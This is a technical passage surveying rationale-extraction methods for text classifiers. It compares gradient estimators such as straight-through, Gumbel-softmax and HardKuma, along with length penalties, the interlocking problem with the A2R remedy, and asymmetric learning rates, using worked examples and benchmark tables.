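But a neural network's loss is not linear, which makes the straight-through gradient biased. *What to Do When Your Discrete Optimization Is the Size of a Neural Network?* describes a simple case, due to Tucker and colleagues, in which the Gumbel estimators fail, and finds that straight-through fails on it too. The loss is (m − C)², where m is 1 if the word is selected and 0 if not, and C is close to 0.5. If C = 0.49, the loss is 0.2601 with the word and 0.2401 without it, so the best generator never selects the word. The exact gradient is 0.02 for every p, the probability of selecting the word. The basic straight-through method instead uses the slope 2(m − 0.49), which is 1.02 when m is 1 and −0.98 when m is 0. The average slope is 2p − 0.98, which is zero at p = 0.49. Training settles there and keeps selecting the word about half the time, because the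 slopes push m towards 0.49, a value that a yes-or-no variable cannot take.

Nobody has a general bound on how much this matters for rationales. Paulus, Maddison and Krause (2020) note in *Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator* that the soft Gumbel gradient is unbiased for the loss with soft masks, but straight-through estimators are not known to be unbiased for any loss. Straight-through estimators are popular because they leave the prediction step unchanged and tend to have low variance.

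The experiments by Jang and colleagues support the soft version more than the straight-through one. The researchers trained networks with yes-or-no variables to complete images of handwritten digits and, separately, to model whole digits. They measured test loss, so lower scores are better.

| Method | Completing digits | Modelling digits |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 72.0 | 112.2 |
| Basic straight-through | 58.9 | 116.0 |
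| Soft Gumbel-softmax | 58.5 | 105.0 |
| Straight-through Gumbel-softmax | 59.3 | 111.5 |

The soft version performed best on both tasks. Straight-through Gumbel-softmax clearly beat REINFORCE on the first task but only barely on the second. Images of digits also differ greatly from reviews, so these results are only weak evidence about which method finds better rationales.

In rationale extraction, the Gumbel approach became the usual choice mainly because it is easier to train. Bao and colleagues used it in 2018 "to encourage fast and stable convergence" when generating rationales for beer reviews. *Learn from A Rationalist* calls it a standard component of the field and uses the straight-through version.

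Noise draws that lead to the same choice can still give very different slopes. In the temperature table, both draws select "ruby", but at temperature 0.1 their slopes are 0.001 and 2.5. To reduce this noise, Paulus and colleagues keep the hard choice and average the slope over many noise draws that would have led to it. The extra draws add little computation because the predictor runs only once. They prove that this averaging never increases the mean squared error of the gradient, although the bias remains. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) addresses the high variance of ReinMax, a more elaborate relative of straight-through. One of its variants brings the variance down to just above that of straight-through, and the paper's stated aim is to do so without adding much bias.

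Some unbiased methods combine REINFORCE with gradients from the predictor. Two of them, REBAR and RELAX, need three forward and two backward passes per sample. *What to Do When Your Discrete Optimization Is the Size of a Neural Network?* reports mixed results for such methods and suggests that the computation might be better used to draw more samples.

### The HardKuma distribution

*Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (Bastings, Aziz and Titov, 2019) introduces the *HardKuma* distribution, designed to produce mask values that are often exactly 0 or 1 but still have a usable gradient. HardKuma builds on the Kumaraswamy distribution, which produces numbers strictly between 0 and 1, and adapts a method that Louizos and colleagues had applied to Gumbel-softmax samples. For each word, the generator outputs two positive shape parameters, a and b, instead of a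 single probability.

Drawing a mask value takes three steps. The first turns a random number u between 0 and 1 into a Kumaraswamy sample:

k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a)

The second stretches the sample to an interval from l to r that extends slightly beyond 0 and 1:

t = l + (r − l)k

The third clips everything below 0 to exactly 0 and everything above 1 to exactly 1:

h = min(1, max(0, t))

With a = b = 0.5 and an interval from −0.1 to 1.1, u = 0.1 gives k = 0.036 and t = −0.057, so the mask value is 0. For u = 0.5, k is 0.563 and the mask value is 0.575. For u = 0.9, k is 0.980 and t is 1.076, so the mask value is 1.

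The chances of an exact 0 and an exact 1 follow from the probability that a Kumaraswamy sample falls below a given k, which is

F(k) = 1 − (1 − k^a)^b

The mask value is 0 whenever k is below 0.1/1.2 = 0.083, which has probability F(0.083) = 0.157. It is 1 whenever k is above 1.1/1.2 = 0.917, which has probability 1 − F(0.917) = 0.206. The remaining 64% of samples fall between 0 and 1. The generator can make an exact 0 or 1 much more likely by changing the shape. With a = 0.1 and b = 2, for example, the chance of an exact 0 is 95%.

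For values between 0 and 1, the gradient passes from the predictor through h, t and k to the shape parameters. A clipped value has a slope of zero, so the prediction error gives no gradient for that word in that draw. A word with a 95% chance of an exact 0 therefore gets a gradient from the prediction error in only about one draw in twenty. The penalties don't have this problem, because they use the probability that a word's value is not zero, which has an exact formula that can be differentiated directly. Bastings and colleagues also use that formula to steer the model towards a chosen selection rate.

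The gradient is unbiased for HardKuma's training objective. But that objective includes fractional masks, so HardKuma changes the 2016 objective as well as the gradient estimator.

The final rationale can also contain fractional mask values. At test time, the model takes the most likely of three outcomes for each word: exactly 0, exactly 1, or something in between. If a value in between is most likely, the model uses the mean of the unstretched Kumaraswamy distribution. For the shape (0.5, 0.5), the mask value is 0.53, so the predictor receives the word at about half strength. Unless the display shows the mask values, a reader cannot tell this highlighted word from one at full strength.

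### Results with HardKuma

Bastings and colleagues repeated the beer experiment with HardKuma and with their own version of the 2016 method, which they call Bernoulli after the distribution of a weighted coin toss. The table gives precision. For HardKuma, any word with a mask value above zero counts as selected.

| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernoulli with REINFORCE | 94.8% | 95.1% | 80.5% |
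| HardKuma | 98.1% | 96.8% | 89.8% |

Both methods selected 13% of the words for appearance and 7% for the other two aspects. The gain on palate is large, at more than nine points. The gains on the other aspects are small, partly because there was little room for improvement.

HardKuma also did better on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film-review sentences in five classes from very negative to very positive. With about 40% of the text selected, it reached 45.8% accuracy, against 42.2% for Bernoulli and 47.4% for a classifier that read all the text. The words it dropped were more often neutral.

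These comparisons change more than the gradient estimator. The HardKuma model also trains towards a target selection rate, computes its penalties exactly and can use fractional masks, and any of these might explain part of the gain. Bastings and colleagues tried controlling the selection rate in the same way with the Bernoulli model, but training became unstable and the model sometimes selected every word.

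The ranking also reversed when Jain and colleagues rebuilt both methods on BERT. With unbroken rationales, the label F1 on the film-review sentences, here with two classes, averaged 0.60 for their HardKuma variant and 0.71 for REINFORCE. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, the figures were 0.41 and 0.62. They tuned the REINFORCE model's settings extensively and did not do the same for HardKuma, so the comparison favours REINFORCE. Still, it shows that HardKuma's advantage on the beer reviews does not always carry over to other networks and datasets. One possible reason, according to Jain and colleagues, is that setting word vectors to zero may disturb a pretrained transformer, especially if its lower layers stay fixed during training.

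### Bias, variance and masks at test time

In the table, bias refers to the gradient of the original cost, which assumes that every mask value is 0 or 1.

| Method | Bias | Variance | Mask values in training | Mask values at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | None | High, and grows with text length | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Soft Gumbel-softmax | Yes | Low, except at low temperatures | Between 0 and 1 | 0 or 1 |
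| Straight-through Gumbel-softmax | Yes | Low, except at low temperatures | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| HardKuma | Yes, but none for its own objective | Usually lower than REINFORCE | 0, 1 or between | 0, 1 or between |

All four methods draw masks at random in training, while most systems choose words without randomness at test time, so the masks can differ even when their values match. Suppose a generator gives each word in a 145-word review a probability of 0.1. In training it selects 14 or 15 words per draw on average, but a rule that keeps words with a probability above 0.5 would select none. If every probability is 0.6, the same rule selects the entire review, although the predictor was trained on about 87 words at a time. The difference disappears only as the probabilities approach 0 or 1.

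This may partly explain why Jain and colleagues found that both the REINFORCE and the HardKuma models tended to select either everything or nothing, so they imposed a fixed length at test time. Paranjape and colleagues also keep a fixed share of the text, and argue that random selection at test time makes methods hard to compare. With a fixed share, the generator only has to rank the words or sentences correctly, but this can hide that it never learned to make firm choices.

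A low-variance gradient does not ensure similar results across runs. On news topics, the label F1 of the HardKuma variant ranged from 0.18 to 0.78 across the seeds that Jain and colleagues tried, while REINFORCE stayed within four points. The estimator is therefore only one source of instability, and another is that the two networks depend on each other. Guerreiro and Martins (2021), in *SPECTRA*, blame both sampling and sensitivity to settings for "brittle and fragile" models, and compute the mask deterministically with exact gradients.

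*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) also avoids sampling. It blends each word's vector with an uninformative one, in proportion to a mask value between 0 and 1, so the gradient passes through the mask directly. Its classifier trains on the unaltered text, which removes the risk of training on a poor selection but means there is no guarantee that the words outside the rationale played no part in the prediction.

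## How many words are chosen and whether they form phrases

In 2016, Lei and colleagues introduced a penalty of λ₁ for each selected word and a further penalty for each switch between selected and unselected words. In their beer experiments, the penalty for each switch was 2λ₁.

A phrase inside a text has two ends, so it adds two switches, or 4 units, to the penalty. The penalty for a rationale of n words in k separate phrases is therefore n + 4k units. Four selected words add 4 + 4 = 8 units if they form one phrase and 4 + 16 = 20 if they are all isolated. At λ₁ = 0.0003, these penalties are 0.0024 and 0.006. Both are large compared with 0.0087, the squared error that the best network in the 2016 experiments reached on full reviews.

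A word next to an existing phrase adds 1 unit to the penalty, but a new isolated word adds 5, so it has to reduce the squared error five times as much to be worth selecting. Joining two phrases removes 4 units but adds 1 for each word between them, so selecting a gap of fewer than four words lowers the total loss, provided the extra words don't worsen the prediction. In the ruby review, selecting only "pleasant" and "color" would add 10 units, while selecting "pleasant ruby red-amber color" adds 8. A highlighted phrase can therefore contain words that the generator selected only for continuity and that are not evidence for the prediction.

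### Penalties, budgets and targets

With fixed penalties, the user chooses the two weights and learns the selection rate only after training. The right weights depend on the scale of the prediction loss. For the AskUbuntu questions, Lei and colleagues used values of λ₁ between 0.008 and 0.015, about 40 times as large as for the beer ratings. The length penalty also rises by the same amount with each selected word, so it doesn't favour an intermediate length. Guerreiro and Martins trained the 2016 method with REINFORCE and with Gumbel-softmax. They found the search for good settings "cumbersome", and the models still tended to select either the whole text or nothing.

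A hinge penalty replaces the charge per word with a budget of B words:

λ · max(0, Σₜ mₜ − B)

The penalty is zero up to the budget and increases by λ for each further word. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* uses one budget for selected words and another for switches between selected and unselected words. (Its printed formula applies the switch budget to each pair of neighbouring words, not to the total number of switches. A pair contains at most one switch, so with a budget of one or more the penalty would always be zero.) The generator can still exceed the budget if λ is too small. It can also select far fewer words than the budget allows, because there is no penalty for doing so.

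Penalising the distance to a target share ρ works in both directions:

λ₁ · |(Σₜ mₜ)/L − ρ| + λ₂ · Σₜ |mₜ − mₜ₋₁|

L is the number of words in the text. The table shows the length part of each penalty for a text of 20 words and a target of 4, before multiplying by the weight. The scales differ, so only the pattern within each column matters.

| Words selected | Fixed penalty | Hinge above 4 words | Distance to 20% |
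|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 8 | 4 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 20 | 16 | 0.80 |

Only the distance penalty increases the loss when the generator selects nothing. It also controls the selection rate fairly well. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu and colleagues trained the 2016 method with this penalty and a target of 10%, and it selected between 9.3% and 10.1% of the words on the three beer aspects. But the penalty sets the same target for every text, so the generator has to add other words when a reviewer makes only one short remark about appearance, and has to omit part of the description when it is long.

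### A weight that adjusts itself

Bastings and colleagues let the user set a target rate and let training find the weight of the length penalty. HardKuma's exact formula for the probability qₜ that a word's mask value is not zero makes this possible. The expected number of selected words is Σₜ qₜ, and the expected number of switches is

Σₜ [qₜ(1 − qₜ₊₁) + (1 − qₜ)qₜ₊₁]

If three words have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 of being chosen, the expected count is 1.8. The expected number of switches is 0.26 between the first two words and 0.74 between the last two, or 1.0 in total. These formulas assume the choices are independent given the text. In the beer experiments, each choice depended on earlier ones, so Bastings and colleagues computed the terms one after another along a sampled sequence.

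To reach the target rate r, the method adds λ(R − r) to the loss, where R is the expected rate. The two networks are trained to minimise the total, while λ, called a *Lagrange multiplier*, is adjusted to increase it. When the model selects too much, R − r is positive and λ rises, which increases the penalty for selection, and when it selects too little, λ falls. The formula allows λ to become negative, which would reward selection. On the beer reviews, the model selected exactly the specified share, though the weight for switches was still chosen by hand.

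Guerreiro and Martins had less success with the same method. They found that even with a target rate, it needed careful tuning for each dataset and selected nothing with some random seeds. On beer reviews, its average selection rate ranged from 0% to 17% across five seeds, and its F1 agreement with human marks ranged from 0 to 0.90. The target rate also controls only how many mask values differ from zero, so a word at 5% strength counts as much as one at full strength.

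### A prior on the selection rate

Paranjape and colleagues derive their length control from the *information bottleneck*, a principle for compressing data. In this setting it favours a rationale that carries much information about the label but little about the rest of the text. They mostly select whole sentences, which are already coherent, so they need no penalty on switches. The user sets a *prior* π, the probability of selecting a sentence before reading it, and training minimises

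cross-entropy + β · Σⱼ KL(pⱼ, π)

Here pⱼ is the generator's probability of selecting sentence j, and β is a weight. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far pⱼ is from the prior:

KL(p, π) = p · log(p/π) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − π))

For π = 0.2, the penalty is 0 for a sentence with p = 0.2, 1.61 for one that is certain to be selected, and 0.22 for one that is certain to be omitted. The penalty therefore discourages any firm decision, but discourages selection much more than omission.

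The bottleneck alone would not guarantee a short rationale. Paranjape and colleagues point out that a mask of all ones doesn't depend on the text, yet passes the whole text to the predictor. They avoid this by keeping π below 0.5. If people mark about 10% of a text, the user can set π to 0.1. Without such marks, the user has to tune π.

They compared this prior with a hinge penalty. The table shows the average share of sentences selected over 100 runs.

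| Dataset | Target | Hinge | Prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 20% | 17% | 21% |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 25% | 11% | 26% |
| Movie reviews | 40% | 38% | 42% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 20% | 4% | 22% |
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | 20% | 10% | 20% |

The prior comes within two points of every target, while the hinge falls short of all of them, in one case by 16 points. But the average can be near the target even if the generator made no clear choices. The prior's penalty is zero only when every sentence has a selection probability of exactly π, which means no sentence has been singled out. Once all the probabilities are 0 or 1, each selected sentence adds log((1 − π)/π) more to the penalty than an unselected one, or 1.39 for π = 0.2. The prior then acts as a fixed penalty per selected sentence and no longer favors the target rate. Some of the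 close agreement in the table may therefore come from sentences whose probabilities stayed near π.

Paranjape and colleagues suggest that the prior adapts better to each text than the hinge does, because the number of selected sentences varied more with the prior (a variance of 1.91 against 0.84 on BoolQ). This is weak evidence, since longer selections vary more in length anyway. If a generator selected sentences at random, the variance would be about 4.5 times as large at a selection rate of 22% as at 4%.

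The prior also gave better predictions than the hinge. When all methods kept the same share of sentences at test time, its F1 for the predicted labels was higher on all five datasets in the table, by 0.4 to 2.2 points. On beer reviews, agreement with human marks was 53.1% for the prior, 49.3% for the hinge, 48.2% without a length penalty and 28.6% with a fixed penalty. So a badly balanced penalty can be worse than training without one and cutting the rationale to length afterwards. In a smaller test that selected words instead of sentences, the prior beat the hinge by 1.5 points on movie reviews and 1.4 on MultiRC.

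### A budget inside the mask

The methods so far all add a term to the loss, which the generator can trade against accuracy. In SPECTRA, the system of Guerreiro and Martins, the budget is a condition on the mask itself. The generator gives each word a score cₜ. In simplified form, the mask consists of the values between 0 and 1 that maximise

Σₜ cₜmₜ + Σₜ rₜmₜmₜ₊₁ − ½ · Σₜ mₜ²

subject to Σₜ mₜ ≤ B. The user sets B as a percentage of the text.

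The numbers rₜ are never negative and act as a bonus for selecting neighbouring words, which is close to a penalty on switches. Inside a text, the number of switches is twice the number of selected words minus twice the number of selected neighbouring pairs. An unbroken phrase of four words contains three such pairs, so it has 8 − 6 = 2 switches. If the number of selected words stays the same, the bonus and the penalty therefore have the same effect.

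The squared term makes the mask change gradually as the scores change, which gives SPECTRA its exact gradients. Niculae and Martins (2020) developed this type of layer and the algorithms for its gradients in *LP-SparseMAP*. The layer can enforce hard logical constraints, such as a maximum number of ones, inside a neural network.

The squared term also leads to fractional mask values. Suppose three words have scores of 1.2, 0.9 and 0.1, with no bonus for neighbours and a budget of one word. The best mask is 0.65, 0.35 and 0, which highlights two words. The number of highlighted words can exceed the budget because the budget only limits the sum of the mask values.

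SPECTRA's main advantage is that its results vary less between runs. On beer reviews, with a budget of 10%, its agreement with human marks averaged 0.61 across five seeds and ranged from 0.56 to 0.68. HardKuma averaged 0.37, but its best seed reached 0.90. On hotel reviews, HardKuma agreed more with human marks, scoring 0.52 to SPECTRA's 0.37. Rationale length may explain some of this difference, because HardKuma selected 9% of the words, which was closer to the share that people marked than SPECTRA's budget of 15%. The two systems predicted the hotel labels almost equally well, with F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.90.

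### What shorter rationales cost

On the test set of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, HardKuma with about 40% of the words was 1.6 points less accurate than a classifier that read the full text. Bastings and colleagues say that it reached the full-text baseline, but it did so only on the validation set, where that baseline was 46.3% with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. HardKuma was more accurate than the Bernoulli version at every selection rate they tried. On beer ratings, its advantage shrank as the model selected more words.

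Longer rationales don't always agree better with human marks. Liu and colleagues trained RNP, the name later papers give the 2016 method, on beer appearance at three selection rates. People marked 18.5% of the words in the test reviews. The figures in brackets are the highest values possible at each rate.

| Selected | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.1% | 79.7% | 69.3% (100%) | 37.6% (55%) | 48.8% (71%) |
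| 19.8% | 86.3% | 69.8% (93%) | 74.6% (100%) | 72.1% (97%) |
| 30.4% | 84.3% | 52.9% (61%) | 86.7% (100%) | 65.7% (76%) |

The limits follow from counting words. If people mark 18 words in a text of 100 and the generator selects 10, it can find at most 10 of the 18, so recall cannot exceed 56%. With the more exact figures of 10.1% and 18.5%, the limit is 55%. In general,

recall = precision × share selected / share marked

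For the first row this gives 69.3% × 10.1/18.5 = 37.8%, which matches the reported 37.6% apart from rounding.

The same arithmetic explains most of the drop in precision at 30%. A generator that selects 30.4% of the words when people marked only 18.5% must select many unmarked ones, and its precision of 52.9% is not far below the maximum of 61%. Comparing F1 between methods that select different amounts of text can therefore be misleading, because a method can score higher simply by selecting closer to the share of words that people marked.

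The loss of accuracy at 10% is more informative because it shows that the generator, at least as trained here, did not fit everything the predictor needed into a tenth of the review. The small drop in accuracy when the selected share rises from 20% to 30% may be noise, since these results come from a single random seed.

The other aspects were less regular. For smell, precision fell from 81.3% to 43.6% when the selection rate rose from 10% to 20%, although the maximum possible at 20% was about 75%. The generator had found a worse set of words rather than just adding unmarked words to a good set. For palate, recall fell from 77.0% to 71.0% when the rate rose from 20% to 30%. Each rate requires a new training run, so a longer rationale does not necessarily contain the shorter one.

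Requiring unbroken phrases can make predictions worse. Using models trained with REINFORCE, Guerreiro and Martins compared the highest-scoring words with the highest-scoring unbroken span of the same length. On IMDB film reviews, F1 for the predicted labels fell from 0.84 with separate words to 0.65 with a single span. On news topics, it fell from 0.92 to 0.86. On beer reviews, however, spans agreed better with the human marks, with an F1 of 0.35 compared with 0.19 for separate words, because those marks cover whole sentences.

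A method that favours phrases also needs a limit on how many words it selects. Guerreiro and Martins tested *fusedmax*, a form of attention that gives neighbouring words equal weights and can set weights to exactly zero, but does not control the selection rate. When all the weights are equal, it selects the whole text as one phrase. On the treebank it selected 60% of the words on average, ranging from 14% to 100% depending on the seed.

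### Diminishing returns

The prediction loss also gives the generator little incentive to complete a rationale, partly because different pieces of evidence overlap. Liu and colleagues identified this problem in *Breaking Free from MMI* (maximum mutual information).

Take two phrases R₁ and R₂ that both indicate the label Y. The information in the pair is

I(Y; R₁, R₂) = I(Y; R₁) + I(Y; R₂ | R₁)

The last term is the information the second phrase adds about the label once the first is known. Suppose that positive and negative labels are equally common, each phrase points to the right label 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Either phrase alone provides 0.53 bits. Together they provide 0.74 bits, so the second phrase adds only 0.21. If selecting it requires a new highlight elsewhere in the text, a fixed penalty on its words and on two more switches may exceed this smaller gain.

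The predictor's output function has a similar effect. The predictor sums the evidence into a score and converts it to a probability with the function σ. If each phrase raises the score for the correct label by 2, starting from 0, the cross-entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.127 with the first phrase and to 0.018 with the second. A third would lower it by only 0.016, and the generator's gradient shrinks accordingly.

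Adding words does not always bring diminishing returns. In "not good", each word may be weak evidence on its own, because "not" also appears in praise and "good" in complaints, but together they are clearly negative. Liu and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the second part can add more than it would alone. Their argument therefore applies to repeated evidence, such as reviews that praise the same thing several times.

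With a target rate, the generator has to select a certain share of the text, so selecting fewer words no longer has a benefit. But if the last few words it selects hardly affect the loss, training does little to favour them over irrelevant words, and the generator may fill the rest of its quota with those. Liu and colleagues used such a target in their experiments.

In their remedy, N2R (short for "norm to rationale"), the generator lengthens the predictor's vector for the rationale, Enc(Z), by minimising

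−log ‖Enc(Z)‖

where ‖ ‖ is the vector's length, or *norm*. The penalties on rate and switches remain. Training alternates between the networks, and the predictor stays fixed while the generator learns. The label does not appear in the generator's loss at all and affects it only through what the predictor has learned.

The idea comes from research on detecting unfamiliar inputs. A trained layer typically responds to only some of the directions in which its input can vary. Liu and colleagues give the example of a layer that takes four numbers and ignores the last. An input of (1, 0, 0, 0) produces a vector with norm √3, and an input of (0, 0, 0, 1) produces one with norm zero. They show that the norm grows in proportion to the useful share of the input, so the last marked words would count as much as the first. The proof assumes that useful information is spread evenly over the dimensions,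 which they say may not hold in practice. But when they restored marked words to damaged rationales, the norm kept growing after the cross-entropy had levelled off, which supports the general trend.

The table shows F1 scores measured against human marks and averaged over five seeds, with about 15% of the words selected. In the last column, the generator's loss combines cross-entropy and the norm.

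| Dataset | Cross-entropy (RNP) | Norm | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 66.5% | 72.7% | 75.2% |
| Beer, smell | 65.8% | 68.7% | 71.3% |
| Hotel, service | 46.8% | 48.6% | 49.5% |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 35.6% | 39.8% | 40.4% |

The combination did best on all four, which fits the idea that cross-entropy helps find the first evidence and the norm helps find the rest. For smell, the gain from the norm alone is small compared with the variation between RNP's runs, which had a standard deviation of 10.4 points. The norm version varied by only 1.1 points, so its stability may be more important than the gain. With BERT as the encoder and 10% of the words selected, F1 for appearance was 49.9%, compared with 25.2% for RNP, though Liu and colleagues copied the RNP figure from another paper.

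These scores do not show directly that the norm completes partial rationales. At a fixed selection rate, recall rises and falls with precision, so a method that finds better words from the start would produce the same pattern as one that adds missing words. On film reviews averaging 774 words, where evidence is likely to be scattered, the norm version had the best F1, at 37.4%, but its recall of 31.7% was lower than the 35.8% reached by an earlier method that still used mutual information.

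## How joint training gets stuck and what can replace it

Controlling the length of a rationale helps only if the predictor does better with informative words than with uninformative ones, which is often not the case during joint training. The predictor learns only from the words the generator selects, and the generator learns only from the predictor's errors on those words. *Learn from A Rationalist* calls this a "chicken and egg" problem.

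Suppose the task is to predict a beer's appearance rating, but the generator at first selects phrases about aroma, such as "caramel and happiness". People who like a beer's smell often like its looks too, so the predictor learns to make fairly good predictions from these phrases. It has rarely received a phrase about colour, so its output for "ruby red-amber color" is close to arbitrary. When the generator selects that phrase, the error goes up, and training makes the generator less likely to select it again. The predictor then receives more aroma phrases and adapts to them further.

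### Interlocking

*Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) calls this trap *interlocking* and illustrates it with a two-sentence text from which the generator selects one sentence. The table applies the paper's invented loss values to a sentence about colour, which is the better evidence, and a sentence about aroma.

| | Predictor fitted to colour | Predictor fitted to aroma |
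|---|---|---|
| Generator selects colour | 1 | 10 |
| Generator selects aroma | 20 | 2 |

The loss is lowest, at 1, when both networks use the colour sentence. If both use the aroma sentence, the loss is 2 and they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can lower the loss by switching alone. The loss rises to 10 if only the generator switches, and to 20 if only the predictor does.

Joint training can reach the bad equilibrium even when the generator starts out mostly right. Let p be the probability of selecting the colour sentence. The average loss is 20 − 19p with a predictor fitted to colour and 2 + 8p with one fitted to aroma. The aroma predictor has the lower loss until p reaches 2/3. If the predictor always adapts to the generator, the loss rises from 2 at p = 0 to 7.3 at p = 2/3, then falls to 1 at p = 1. A generator that starts by selecting the colour sentence 60% of the time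 can lower its loss by selecting it less often, and ends up never selecting it.

Yu and colleagues prove that the loss after the predictor has adapted is a *concave* function of the selection probabilities, so it can have a hill in the middle but no valley. For a fixed predictor, the average loss is a straight line in p, and taking the lowest of many straight lines at each p gives a concave curve. Training then tends towards the ends of the curve, where the generator makes the same choice every time, and one end can be worse than the other.

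The theorem shows that traps are possible, but not that every dataset has one, because a straight line also counts as concave. A predictor that handled both sentences well would have an average loss of p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p, which falls steadily as selection shifts towards the colour sentence. The trap requires a predictor that has learned one kind of rationale at the expense of another.

Yu and colleagues found signs of the same problem in real training runs. When they trained RNP to predict smell or palate, it selected the reviewer's overall verdict in more than 20% of reviews during the first seven passes through the data. They saw no severe interlocking when they trained it to predict appearance.

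### A second predictor that reads the full text

Soft attention avoids part of the problem. If the predictor receives both sentences, each scaled by a weight, it keeps learning about both. Yu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the loss is then convex, so training has no poor local minimum to get stuck in. The main assumption is that the loss curves upwards strongly enough as the weights change, compared with the increase in loss from using a predictor tuned to slightly different weights. But the minimum usually gives some weight to both sentences, because together they contain more information than either alone, so attention does not produce a rationale by itself.

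Their method, A2R (attention-to-rationale), trains two predictors alongside the generator. The generator gives each word or sentence a weight. The attention predictor reads the full text and uses the weights to combine its internal representations. The rationale predictor reads only the parts with the highest weights, up to a fixed share of the text. Training minimises

rationale predictor: L_hard + λ · JS

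generator and attention predictor: L_soft + λ · JS

L_hard and L_soft are the prediction losses of the rationale predictor and the attention predictor. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart their predicted probabilities are. The generator gets no gradient from L_hard, so a rationale predictor that has adapted to bad words cannot directly push the generator to select them. It still has some influence on the generator through JS, which pushes the two predictors to make similar predictions. After training, A2R discards the attention predictor, so the final prediction depends only on the selected words.

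To test the method, Yu and colleagues deliberately created the trap by first training the rationale predictor only on the opening sentence of each beer review, which is usually about appearance. They then started joint training on smell or palate. Fewer than 1% of the test reviews have their marked smell or palate words in the opening sentence. The table gives F1 against the words people marked and, in brackets, the share of reviews in which the system still selected the opening sentence.

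| Aspect | Passes on the opening sentence | RNP | A2R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smell | 10 | 61.5% (14.5%) | 69.2% (10.4%) |
| Smell | 15 | 49.3% (31.2%) | 51.7% (35.7%) |
| Smell | 20 | 11.0% (80.5%) | 46.3% (41.5%) |
| Palate | 10 | 5.5% (63.9%) | 45.5% (27.5%) |
| Palate | 15 | 1.3% (83.1%) | 27.7% (58.0%) |
| Palate | 20 | 0.6% (100%) | 0.6% (97.0%) |

A2R often succeeds where RNP gets stuck, but it fails completely in the last row. Yu and colleagues repeated that run with λ = 0, so that the generator learned from the attention predictor alone. In theory this version should not interlock, but it still selected the opening sentence in 97.3% of reviews. They suspect that the predictor's gradient had become too small to correct the selection. A loss with a better shape is therefore not enough to keep training from getting stuck. Label accuracy was a poor indicator of the problem, as RNP still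 predicted 75.6% of palate labels correctly while selecting the opening sentence every time.

In a second test, each review began with an added comma or full stop. The mark matched the label in 70% to 80% of reviews, which made it a weaker clue than the real evidence. On the palate aspect with a 75% match, RNP selected the opening sentence in every review and had an F1 of 0.6%, while A2R reached 47.9%.

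The gains are smaller on unaltered reviews. A2R raised F1 from 65.9% to 70.0% for smell and from 51.0% to 58.0% for palate, but only from 72.8% to 72.9% for appearance. The small gain for appearance fits the explanation, since appearance had shown little interlocking. On film reviews, F1 rose from 24.1% to 34.9%.

These gains have not carried over to every setting. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* compared A2R with a plain generator and predictor on film reviews and scientific abstracts. When each method selected as many words as people had marked, A2R agreed slightly less with the human marks on both datasets (0.486 against 0.508, and 0.264 against 0.270). Its label F1 on the abstracts was also much lower (0.654 against 0.753).

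### A slower predictor

*Decoupled Rationalization with Asymmetric Learning Rates* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) keeps the original two networks and changes only their learning rates, which determine how far each training step moves the weights. Its method, DR, gives the predictor a lower learning rate than the generator. The ratio of the predictor's rate to the generator's equals the share of words selected, so if the generator selects 10% of the words, the predictor's rate is a tenth of the generator's.

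Their reasoning starts from how steeply the predictor's output changes as its input changes. The *Lipschitz constant* L is the largest possible difference in output between two rationales, relative to the distance between them. Take a negative review, with a correct output of 0, and a positive one, with a correct output of 1. If the predictor's errors on them are ε₁ and ε₂, its outputs differ by 1 − ε₁ − ε₂, so the distance d between the two rationales must satisfy

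d ≥ (1 − ε₁ − ε₂)/L

With errors of 0.1 each, the rationales must be at least 0.4 apart if L = 2, but only 0.04 apart if L = 20. A steeper predictor, with a larger L, can thus predict both labels correctly from two rationales that hardly differ, such as two punctuation marks. With a flatter predictor, the generator must select rationales that differ more, such as praise in one review and a complaint in the other.

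The generator can reduce the error by increasing d, and the predictor can reduce it by increasing L. If the predictor learns more slowly, more of the reduction comes from the generator. Liu and colleagues kept the generator's learning rate fixed and varied the predictor's from ten times that rate to a fifteenth of it. The estimated L grew very rapidly when the predictor learned faster than the generator and stayed much smaller when it learned more slowly. They also limited L directly with spectral normalisation, which improved the rationales but made the predictions worse.

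The argument assumes that rationales far apart are probably informative. In hotel reviews, the words people marked in positive and negative reviews were further apart, on average, than randomly selected words. But the assumption may not hold for every pair, since two meaningless words can also have very different vectors. The rule for setting the ratio is also a heuristic. Liu and colleagues reason that the predictor should learn more cautiously because it receives only part of the text.

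Still, the improvement is large and appears on every aspect they tested. The table shows F1 against human marks.

| Dataset | Equal rates (RNP) | Slower predictor (DR) |
|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 73.2% | 84.5% |
| Beer, smell | 64.9% | 77.3% |
| Beer, palate | 61.5% | 67.4% |
| Hotel, location | 47.1% | 57.0% |
| Hotel, service | 33.5% | 47.2% |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 31.6% | 41.8% |

The exact ratio seems to matter little. On the beer reviews, ratios of 1/5, 1/10 and 1/15 all gave much better rationales than equal rates. Unequal rates also do little harm to label accuracy, which rose on four of the six aspects and fell by 1.0 to 1.5 points on the other two, hotel location and service.

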